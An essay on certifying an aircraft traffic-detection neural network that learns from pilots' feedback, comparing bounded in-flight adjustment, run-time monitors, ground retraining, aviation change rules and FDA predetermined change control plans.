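The F-15 fell back on its conventional control laws whenever a monitor switched the network off. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes a general form of this design, the Simplex architecture, which he attributes to Lui Sha. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft inside limits that a certified controller can handle. A monitor calculates how close the aircraft is to those limits, and the certified controller takes over when the aircraft reaches them. The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers similar arrangements for aircraft functions too complex to verify completely. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary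 Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) consider such monitoring during operation as an alternative to the usual development process.

For a traffic detector, the updated model would be the untrusted part and the approved model the fallback, but the monitor would need a way to detect when the updated model is wrong. On the F-15, sensors measured acceleration directly, and engineers knew before the flight how much the airframe could bear. Checking a detector's output requires determining whether there really is a glider ahead, which is the detector's own task. The monitor therefore needs a way to check for traffic that doesn't depend on the camera.

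Position reports by radio can't settle the question, because not every aircraft transmits. A terrain map might help to identify a rock, since the software knows the aircraft's position and the camera's direction, but a glider in front of a slope can appear in the same direction as a rock on it. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to measure distance, for example with radar, and gliders often reflect radar weakly. A designer who fitted a sensor good enough to do this would probably already use it for detection.

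The FAA also asks why the backup in such designs isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. Supporters of in-flight learning would answer that the updated model does better in unfamiliar conditions. But the approved model is least reliable there, so over fresh snow the monitor would fall back on the detector that mistakes rocks for aircraft. Rushby sees a similar problem with damaged aircraft, where the certified controller's limits may no longer apply and an adaptive controller would have to fly without them. Rushby thinks an automatic switch to that mode would be impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would ever use a manual one.

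A simpler rule, which needs no source of truth, would be to display every alert that either the approved model or the updated one gives. An update could then add alerts but never remove any, so the detector would find at least as many aircraft as the approved model does. This might help with gliders that the approved model misses and the pilot reports. But it would rule out fewer false alerts, the main benefit in the invented example.

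The designer could also borrow from the floating limiter and cap how many alerts an update may remove. With a cap of three per flight, the worst possible update would hide 3 of the 16 aircraft that the approved model finds, lowering recall from 95% to 77%. With a cap of one, recall would stay at 89% or higher, but at least three of the four false alerts would remain. Once the updated model reached the cap, the software would stop learning and return to the approved model. Like the rule that shows all alerts, a cap requires running both models on every image.

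### Testing an update, and undoing it

In an acceptance test, the software updates a copy of the current model, runs the copy on stored images and switches to it only if it does well enough. With the 590 stored encounters from the earlier example, the test takes about as much computation as processing 110 camera images. A computer with enough spare capacity for one extra image a second would need almost two minutes, which is an acceptable delay if the other aircraft has already passed. The test can catch an update that makes the model worse at detecting familiar aircraft, but not one that makes it worse only in conditions missing from the stored images.

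Some harmful updates will still pass, so the software should be able to undo them. It can keep a copy of the approved parameters in memory that updates cannot overwrite. For a network of ten million parameters, the copy takes up about 40 megabytes, and the software can restore it between two camera images. The software should also delete the verdicts that led to the harmful update, or at least stop learning from them, because otherwise it may repeat the mistake.

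An update that is undone only after an alarm stays in use until the alarm goes off. Verdicts take several flights to reveal a decline, and position reports reveal only a severe one sooner, so most harmful updates would remain in use until landing.

Restoring the approved parameters at every landing doesn't depend on an alarm, and it keeps errors from accumulating across flights. Regular restoration worked well in the long RDumb tests. In the invented flight, the pilot has a 39% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one real aircraft. Without restoration, the model would have learned from about five such mistakes after ten flights. With restoration, each mistake affects the model only until landing, about an hour on average.

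Because the parameters are restored at landing, the model has to learn about the rocks again on every flight. The expected saving of 1.3 false alerts per flight already accounts for this, since it was calculated for a single flight that starts from the restored parameters. If the updates were kept between flights, the saving would approach all four false alerts after enough flights, so restoring the parameters gives up about two thirds of the possible benefit.

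### Changing the alerts instead of the model

Pilots can already silence some warnings without changing the system that produces them. Many terrain warning systems have an inhibit switch, which pilots can use, for example, when landing at an airfield missing from the system's database. The switch does not change the terrain data, and the pilot can turn the alerts back on.

A traffic detector could offer a similar button for a single track. If the pilot wrongly rejects a glider, the system stops warning about that glider but still warns of the next one. This is still dangerous, because the pilot has silenced warnings about an aircraft that he or she failed to recognise. The software should therefore keep the symbol on the display and restore the warning if the time to collision falls below, say, 25 seconds. The button also has to work while the traffic is still in view, whereas a question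 used only to train the model can wait until the traffic has passed.

Silencing a track doesn't prevent an alert for the next rock. For fixed objects, the software could remember the position and stop alerting there. The pilot in the earlier example correctly rejects the white water tower on 27% of flights, so the alerts would stop after about four flights on average. The software would then also ignore any aircraft at the tower's position, so the silent zone has to be small and close to the ground.

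*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI for Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting a pilot's answers to alerts change which alerts appear later. This may be the closest published design to learning from verdicts in flight, although it doesn't involve a perception model and has run only in a flight simulator. The software compares the positions given by satellite navigation, inertial sensors and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. If one position differs from the others, the software can warn the pilot that its source is unreliable, and the pilot accepts or rejects the warning.

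The software never warns about normal differences and always warns about dangerous ones, regardless of the pilot's feedback. At the two levels in between, it learns what the pilot wants. An accepted warning counts as +1 and a rejected one as −1, and the software comes to prefer whichever choice has earned more. Coloured bars on the display show the pilot what it has learned. In the tests, a script played the pilot, and the software learned to match the script's preferences.

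With three sensors and two adjustable levels, there are only 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of warnings, so engineers could test them all. The software learns which warnings the pilot wants, not whether they are true, so the pilot's feedback can't be factually wrong as it could be for a traffic detector. However, when the team checked a formal model of the design, it found that an unreliable sensor could stay in use if the pilot didn't respond, even though a reliable one was available. The full design therefore lets the software change sensors by itself after five seconds without an answer, if the error is within a safety threshold.

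A traffic detector could apply the same scheme to its network's output. It would always warn of aircraft less than 40 seconds from collision, never sound a warning for aircraft moving away, and learn from the pilot how much to report in other cases. The network wouldn't learn to recognise rocks this way, but the system could become less annoying without losing its ability to detect gliders.

### A shift of at most 0.15

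The mildest change to the detector itself is the shared bias, the number that the network adds to every object's log-odds. Suppose verdicts may only lower this bias, and by no more than 0.15 in total. At the lower limit, an object needs original log-odds of at least 0.15 to cause an alert, which corresponds to a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15)) ≈ 0.537.

The update can therefore remove only detections that scored between 0.50 and 0.537, no matter how many verdicts the pilot gives or how many of them are wrong.

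Engineers can measure the worst case before the aircraft takes off. In the earlier test on 300 aircraft, the worst-case shift lost 9 detections, lowering recall from 95% to 92%. Any smaller shift loses fewer. If the software moves the bias only in steps of 0.01, there are 16 possible settings, and engineers can test each one with the tracker included.

The designer should regard 92% as the normal recall, not as an unlikely worst case, because verdicts can only lower the bias and it will eventually reach the limit. At the earlier step size of 0.5, a single rejection of an object that scored 0.70 lowers the bias by 0.5 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.15, which is the whole range. At a step size of 0.05, each such rejection lowers it by only about 0.015, so it reaches the limit after about ten rejections, or six flights. If the software also restored the approved value at each landing, the bias would typically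 move by only about 0.02 per flight, too little to matter.

The benefit is also small. Suppose the scores of the four false alerts are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. Only 9% of them fall below 0.537, so the lowest setting removes 0.4 false alerts per flight, but it also loses 0.5 real aircraft. Precision rises from 80% to 81%, and recall falls by three points. The adjustment would be worth making only where false alerts cluster just above the threshold. That may happen over some kinds of ground, but a rock that scores 0.70 is well above the threshold.

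### Why the bound fails for thousands of parameters

Testing the lower limit works for the shared bias because lowering it can only remove detections. Changing a network's other parameters can remove some detections and add others. For example, changing one weight may hide gliders and reveal drones, while changing another may do the opposite, so no single setting is the worst for every aircraft. Testing every combination of upper and lower limits for 1,000 weights would require testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, networks.

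Even a strict limit on how much each weight can change may allow a large change in a detection score, because small changes across many weights add up. For the last layer, engineers can calculate the worst case for each detected aircraft. Suppose no weight may change by more than 0.001, and an aircraft has 1,000 features with an average size of 1. If every weight moves in the harmful direction, the aircraft's log-odds fall by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With a detection threshold of 0.5, that is enough to hide any aircraft that scored below 0.73. With 10,000 features, the log-odds could fall by 10, which would hide an aircraft scored at 0.9999.

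To keep the total within 0.15, each of the 1,000 weights could move by only 0.00015. Recall would then be at least 92%, as with the shared bias. But the update would again be too small to suppress a rock that scores 0.70. The same limit applies to rocks and gliders, since the software can't predict which of them a pilot will reject.

Changes inside the network are even harder to bound because they can compound from layer to layer. If an update makes each of 20 layers respond 5% more strongly, the final output can grow by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. A guarantee that assumes the worst case in every layer would probably be too weak to be useful.

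### Does a bounded shift count as learning?

A detector with an adjustable bias meets the FAA's definition of learning AI because it changes while in operation. The FAA treats learning AI separately because nobody can qualify every version of such a system, but if the bias has only 16 settings, engineers can qualify the detector at each one. The detector then resembles a set of approved frozen models with a switch to select among them, which seems easier to certify.

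Gain scheduling is a similar borderline case in flight control. Many aircraft use it to vary how strongly the controller responds at different speeds and altitudes, following values that engineers have chosen in advance. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, counts this as a partial form of adaptive control and distinguishes it from truly adaptive systems with learning algorithms. Those systems had seen no commercial use after five decades of research, and Jacklin gives certification as the reason.

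The bounded bias is closer to gain scheduling than to learning, with the pilot's verdicts as inputs instead of speed and altitude. It can make the detector more or less cautious about everything, but it can't learn to distinguish a rock from a glider, which was the reason for wanting in-flight learning. "Calibration from pilot feedback" would describe it better and give the pilot a more accurate idea of what the button does.

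### What studies of adaptive systems concluded

NASA commissioned Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues' *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015) from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. The study reviews adaptive and intelligent algorithms for civil aviation and identifies the certification gaps for each approach. It argues that these algorithms are difficult to certify because current certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A detector with 16 settings can still meet this assumption, but one whose whole network learns from pilots can't, because its later behaviour depends on verdicts they haven't given yet.

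The FAA sponsored a related study by NASA and Honeywell, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016). It notes that industrial plants and missiles already used adaptive systems, but civil aviation did not. The researchers found it extremely difficult to say in general whether DO-178C's objectives could apply to adaptive systems. They thought the question could be answered for a specific system, and they went through the objectives one by one for an example controller. They also identified further objectives for the whole system, since checking the software alone may not be enough.

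Research on flight control continues, for example on large aeroplanes in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024). A designer who wants to use pilots' verdicts could follow Wilkinson and colleagues and ask an authority to judge one narrow design, such as a bias with 16 tested settings that returns to its approved value at landing. The designer would still have to show that the benefit of the adjustment outweighs the possible loss of three points of recall.

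## Retraining on the ground between flights

Authorities are unlikely to accept more than a small, bounded adjustment in flight. On the ground, engineers can use pilots' verdicts to retrain the whole network, because they have weeks to check the verdicts and test the result before anyone flies with it. They can also combine verdicts from many aircraft.

### The steps and who is responsible

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
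|---|---|---|
| Record | The aircraft stores image tiles, the model's output and version, the verdict, the time, its own position and position reports from other aircraft | The manufacturer for the recorder, the operator for passing on the data |
| Check | Software compares the verdicts with the position reports, and trained annotators examine the images | The manufacturer |
| Select | Engineers choose training examples and set others aside for testing | The manufacturer |
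| Retrain | Engineers train a new version on old and new examples | The manufacturer |
| Test | Engineers run the approved and new versions on the same encounters | The manufacturer, preferably with a separate team |
| Approve | The company classifies the design change and shows that it meets the rules | The holder of the design approval, and the authority for a major change |
| Release | Mechanics install the new version and record its number | The operator and its maintenance organisation |
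| Monitor | Engineers watch for a decline and withdraw the version if necessary | The holder of the design approval, with reports from operators |

The pilot supplies evidence but isn't responsible for the design, which removes one of the difficulties of learning in flight.

The manufacturer and the holder of the design approval may be different companies. *Behind the Scenes*, a text by Daedalean in Future Transport News, reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for PilotEye's supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. Daedalean supplies the neural network. Avidyne would presumably answer to the FAA for a retrained version, even though Daedalean had trained it. AIN (2024) reported that Daedalean had applied to become an EASA design organisation, which would let it take on more of this responsibility in Europe.

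### A month of verdicts from 200 aircraft

Suppose 200 aircraft carry the hypothetical detector and each makes one two-hour flight a day. In 28 days they make 5,600 flights, and their pilots give 33,600 verdicts. Pilots reject 8,736 detections, about 2,690 of which are of real aircraft. If engineers trained on the verdicts as they came in, almost a third of the examples labeled "no aircraft" would contain an aircraft.

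Checking rejections against position reports removes the easiest mistakes. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean's traffic detection already receives ADS-B and FLARM, a collision warning system common in gliders, so the data for this check may already be on board. In the example, half of all aircraft transmit their position, and the check exposes half of the wrong rejections.

Annotators then examine the remaining 7,392 rejections. At one minute each, this takes 123 hours, or about three weeks for one person. Annotators can replay the recording, which the pilot could not do. A Cessna that is 14 pixels wide at two miles is about 56 pixels wide at half a mile, so they may be able to identify an object in a later image that was unclear in an earlier one.

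Some aircraft never come close enough. Suppose that a quarter of the aircraft still wrongly rejected are too faint for anyone to recognise in the images, and that annotators label all of these as "no aircraft". Suppose they also get 5% of the other cases wrong. (These figures are invented too.)

| Stage | Rejections kept | Of these, real aircraft | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' rejections | 8,736 | 2,688 | 31% |
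| After the position check | 7,392 | 1,344 | 18% |
| After annotation | 6,132 | 386 | 6% |

The remaining errors are few but systematic. None of the 386 aircraft involved transmits a position, and 336 are faint. A network trained on these examples would learn to ignore faint gliders and drones, the aircraft a camera is most needed for. Adding more flights wouldn't help, because the share of such errors would stay the same.

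A stricter rule would reduce this bias. Engineers could keep a rejection only if the annotator can name what caused the alert, such as a rock or a reflection. If annotators can name the cause of 60% of the false alerts, about 3,600 examples remain. One pilot would need more than 3,000 flights to supply that many correct rejections.

Combining data from the fleet also provides a way to identify false alerts that a single aircraft lacks. If five aircraft each pass the white water tower once a day, their detectors give 140 alerts at the same place in 28 days. Moving traffic is unlikely to produce that pattern, except near an airfield where aircraft follow the same circuit. This check needs no verdict, and it can identify false alerts, which ADS-B cannot.

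The fleet's records also cover missed aircraft. At the invented rates, the detector misses about 4,700 in 28 days. ADS-B reveals about 2,360 of them and pilots report about 790, with some overlap. Engineers can mark these aircraft in the stored images and train the network to detect them.

Other biases remain after all these checks. Pilots may answer more often when an alert annoys them, and the fleet has flown for only one month, in one season and mostly over the same places.

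### Retraining and trial release

The engineers should limit the number of training examples from any one place, aircraft or pilot. Otherwise, with 140 encounters with the water tower in the training set, the network could learn more about towers than about gliders. They should also set aside whole regions for testing. If they divided the images at random, the same rock could appear in both the training and test sets, and a network that had memorised it would seem to have improved.

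Retraining needs to mix in old examples so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. Hughes says Daedalean gathered its own examples by arranging encounters with a target aircraft and recording six images a second for 10 to 20 seconds. The company had about 500 hours of video at the time. The invented fleet flies 11,200 hours in 28 days, but it doesn't plan its encounters, and many of the aircraft it meets are far away.

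Simulation can fill some gaps in the training data. According to Avionics News (2023), Daedalean's simulator adds different weather and hazards to landscapes from real flights, which increases the number of images about tenfold. Engineers could use a few real images of gliders over snow to check whether the simulated ones are realistic.

ADS-B identifies about 47,000 of the fleet's encounters in 28 days, far more than the 590 needed for the paired test of overall recall against the approved version. The manufacturer would still have to arrange encounters with gliders and drones that don't transmit ADS-B.

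Even after a successful test, the manufacturer could release the new version to only 20 of the 200 aircraft at first. Those 20 together encounter about 168 transmitting aircraft a day, slightly more than the roughly 145 needed to detect a fall in recall from 95% to 90%. If recall falls, mechanics can reinstall the old version before the other 180 aircraft receive the new one.

Monitoring continues after the full release. The FAA treats it as part of the aircraft's continuous operational safety programme, which would also deal with operating conditions that the designer hadn't considered.

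### A major or a minor change?

Each retrained version changes the approved design. Under Part 21, the EU's rules on aircraft design and production, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A company with the right design organisation approval can approve its own minor changes, but major changes normally need EASA's approval. US rules distinguish major from minor changes in much the same way.

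The difference between minor and major changes affects how often a manufacturer can retrain. A release every 28 days means 13 a year. A company might manage 13 minor changes by itself, but 13 major approvals a year seem unrealistic for either the company or EASA.

EASA wrote its guidance on classifying software changes with conventional code in mind. If a failure could have major or worse effects, new code at assurance level A or B generally makes the change major. A change only to a parameter value is an exception if the new value is within a range the developers have already verified. At level C, PilotEye's target, the change is major if the code changes deeply, for example because the developers re-engineered it.

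Retraining fits this guidance poorly. It leaves the code that runs the network untouched but may change millions of parameters. Its purpose is to make the detector behave differently, which is hard to reconcile with "no appreciable effect", though a manufacturer could argue that the change is minor because the system's function, code and operating conditions stay the same. EASA would probably treat at least the first few retrained versions as major changes, and might become more lenient if those versions caused no trouble.

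### The navigation database as a precedent

Certified aircraft already receive new data every 28 days. Countries publish changes to runways, radio beacons and flight procedures on a shared calendar, and specialised companies convert them into files for each type of navigation system. Authorities approve how these companies process the data instead of approving every file. In many light aircraft, the pilot can load the new file without a mechanic.

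A retrained network resembles such a database in one respect: its parameters also form a data file, and the software that reads the file stays the same. A manufacturer might therefore ask an authority to approve the retraining process once and then accept the files that process produces.

Despite the similarity, a navigation database is easier to check than a retrained network. An engineer can compare a runway's position in the database with the position the country published, and an error at one airport doesn't affect the data for others. No source gives the correct value of a single network parameter, and changing that parameter can affect the response to every image. Countries also announce most changes weeks before they take effect, but engineers get no such notice of changes in how objects look, such as rocks that resemble aircraft after a snowfall.

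A list of known false alerts would be much closer to a navigation database. The manufacturer could collect the positions of water towers and similar objects from the whole fleet, check each one, and send out a new list every 28 days. The frozen network would still detect a listed tower, but the alerting software would ignore it. Engineers could check or delete one entry without affecting any other. Each silent zone would again have to be small, and the list wouldn't prevent false alerts from objects not yet on it, such as an unfamiliar rock in the next valley.

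### Industrial and military practice

Daedalean's stated plan has been to retrain on the ground. Avionics News reported in 2023 that Daedalean's system "will not evolve on the flight deck" once in service, and that data from operational flights would help improve the next release. In 2025 the model was still fixed and the company was not yet using customers' data, so the operational data mentioned in the 2023 article may have come from its own flights and those of its evaluation partners.

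Military products may provide experience from users sooner. Gouverneur told Scerri that unmanned aircraft and uncertified military products serve as "proving grounds" whose lessons feed back into the certified products. ASDNews (2025) reports that joining Destinus significantly speeds up Daedalean's defence work, including navigation without satellite signals.

The fastest retraining reported so far was of a model used on a fighter. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown the AI model on an F-35 from Nellis Air Force Base, in a test called Project Overwatch. The model identified the sources of radio signals, such as radars, and showed its result on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new sources with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded the new version for the next flight. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the company paid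 for the project with its own money, and the model was small enough to run on the aircraft's computers.

Project Overwatch shows that retraining can be quick, but it gives little indication of how long a safe civil update would take. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, points out that the total time is unknown, because the reported time of minutes excludes getting the data from the aircraft and returning the update. Lockheed Martin's announcement includes no accuracy figures or description of how the engineers tested the new version. The labels came from the engineers' tool rather than a pilot's verdict, and the model analysed radio signals rather than images.

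A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot in the test saw results from both the existing identification system and the new one. A civil manufacturer could take the same precaution during a trial release, although two sets of alerts might distract a pilot who flies alone.

An earlier F-35 case comes closer to learning from pilots. On patrols near NATO's eastern border, an F-35 failed to identify a Russian-made SA-20 air defence system, possibly because the SA-20's radar was operating in a mode missing from the aircraft's data. The pilots knew what it was from intelligence reports. The aircraft flagged the signal, and staff on the ground updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. As in the proposed procedure for a traffic detector, people could identify something the system couldn't, and others checked and installed the correction. But the F-35 pilots had outside intelligence,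 whereas a pilot judging a distant speck may have only a brief look.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to review every new version of an AI medical device. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another application. A December 2022 law provides the legal basis.

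The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The table shows these parts for the invented detector.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants to see | What it might contain for the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with their expected frequency | Retrain every 28 days with the same camera and object categories, to reduce false alerts |
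| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with acceptance criteria set in advance | Use only checked verdicts, and reject a version if recall for any type of aircraft falls by more than two percentage points |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks | Fewer false alerts, but a risk of missing faint gliders, which a trial release and separate glider tests should reduce |

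The FDA approves the changes and the method in advance, but the manufacturer still has to produce evidence for every version. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer documents the results in its quality system and tells users what has changed. If a retrained version doesn't meet a criterion, the approved plan doesn't cover it, and releasing it without a new application would generally break the law. The FDA could then have the devices seized.

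A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. Retraining the traffic detector on more daylight images might meet this requirement, but extending it to night flights probably wouldn't.

The FDA will consider automatic updates, including ones that differ between individual devices, and suggests that manufacturers define limits for them. The bounded bias with 16 tested settings would fit this approach well, but retraining the whole network in flight would not, because nobody knows how to test each retrained network before it takes effect.

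Manufacturers already use these plans. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them in all three of its device approval pathways. The National Law Review dates the current version of the guidance to 18 August 2025.

Aviation could probably copy the FDA's approach to planned changes for retraining on the ground. The FAA's issue papers for each project could specify a retraining method and acceptance criteria, and an authority might then treat a version that meets them as a minor change. But US law explicitly exempts planned changes from a new FDA application, and aviation has no equivalent. The similar exception in the EU AI Act doesn't extend to aircraft.

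Evidence may be harder to obtain in aviation than in medicine. A hospital can often use a biopsy to check software that examines skin lesions. When a pilot rejects an alert for a faint object that transmits no position, there may never be a way to confirm whether the pilot was right. An aviation plan would therefore have to rely on arranged encounters with, for example, a glider whose position the manufacturer knows. The manufacturer would have to replace these encounters regularly, because reusing them weakens the test.

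### What the ground route costs

Uploading the images is quick if the aircraft saves only the relevant tiles. At ten tiles per alert, a connection of 20 megabits a second can send a whole flight's tiles in about a minute. Saving six tiles a second for 20 seconds per alert would give annotators a usable film, and the flight's tiles would then total 1.9 gigabytes and take 13 minutes to upload. Even one full image for each second of the flight would take 29 hours to upload, longer than the time until the next day's flight.

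Pilots' privacy is harder to protect. ECA and IFALPA explain that pilots consent to flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from their flights, only for safety monitoring and investigation. Moving the data out of such a programme requires specific further consent, so an airline couldn't simply give its existing recordings to a manufacturer. Removing the pilot's name from a verdict wouldn't make it anonymous, because the time and position often identify the flight. The manufacturer could delete the time and position after the checks, but then it couldn't investigate a doubtful label.

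Retraining one model for the whole fleet also means that a biased training set affects all 200 aircraft, whereas a wrong verdict in flight affects only one. The two pilots' associations list corrupted training data among the security risks of AI in aviation. Engineers on the ground have more time to find corrupted data, but an attacker who gets past them affects every aircraft.

The largest cost is delay. Suppose the manufacturer collects verdicts for 28 days and needs another 28 to check, retrain, test, obtain approval and install. If snow falls on the first day and rocks cause four false alerts on every flight, ground retraining saves nothing for 56 days. In the best case, it then removes all four. Learning in flight, with the approved model restored at each landing, would save an average of 1.3 per flight from the first day. The savings are equal after t days, where

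1.3 × t = 4 × (t − 56),

which gives t ≈ 83. If the snow melts within 12 weeks, learning in flight saves more false alerts that winter, provided that it does no harm. The following winter, the retrained model has the advantage from the first flight, including on aircraft whose pilots never answered a question.

During the flight in which the error occurs, retraining on the ground can't help, and the pilot has to rely on looking out of the window.
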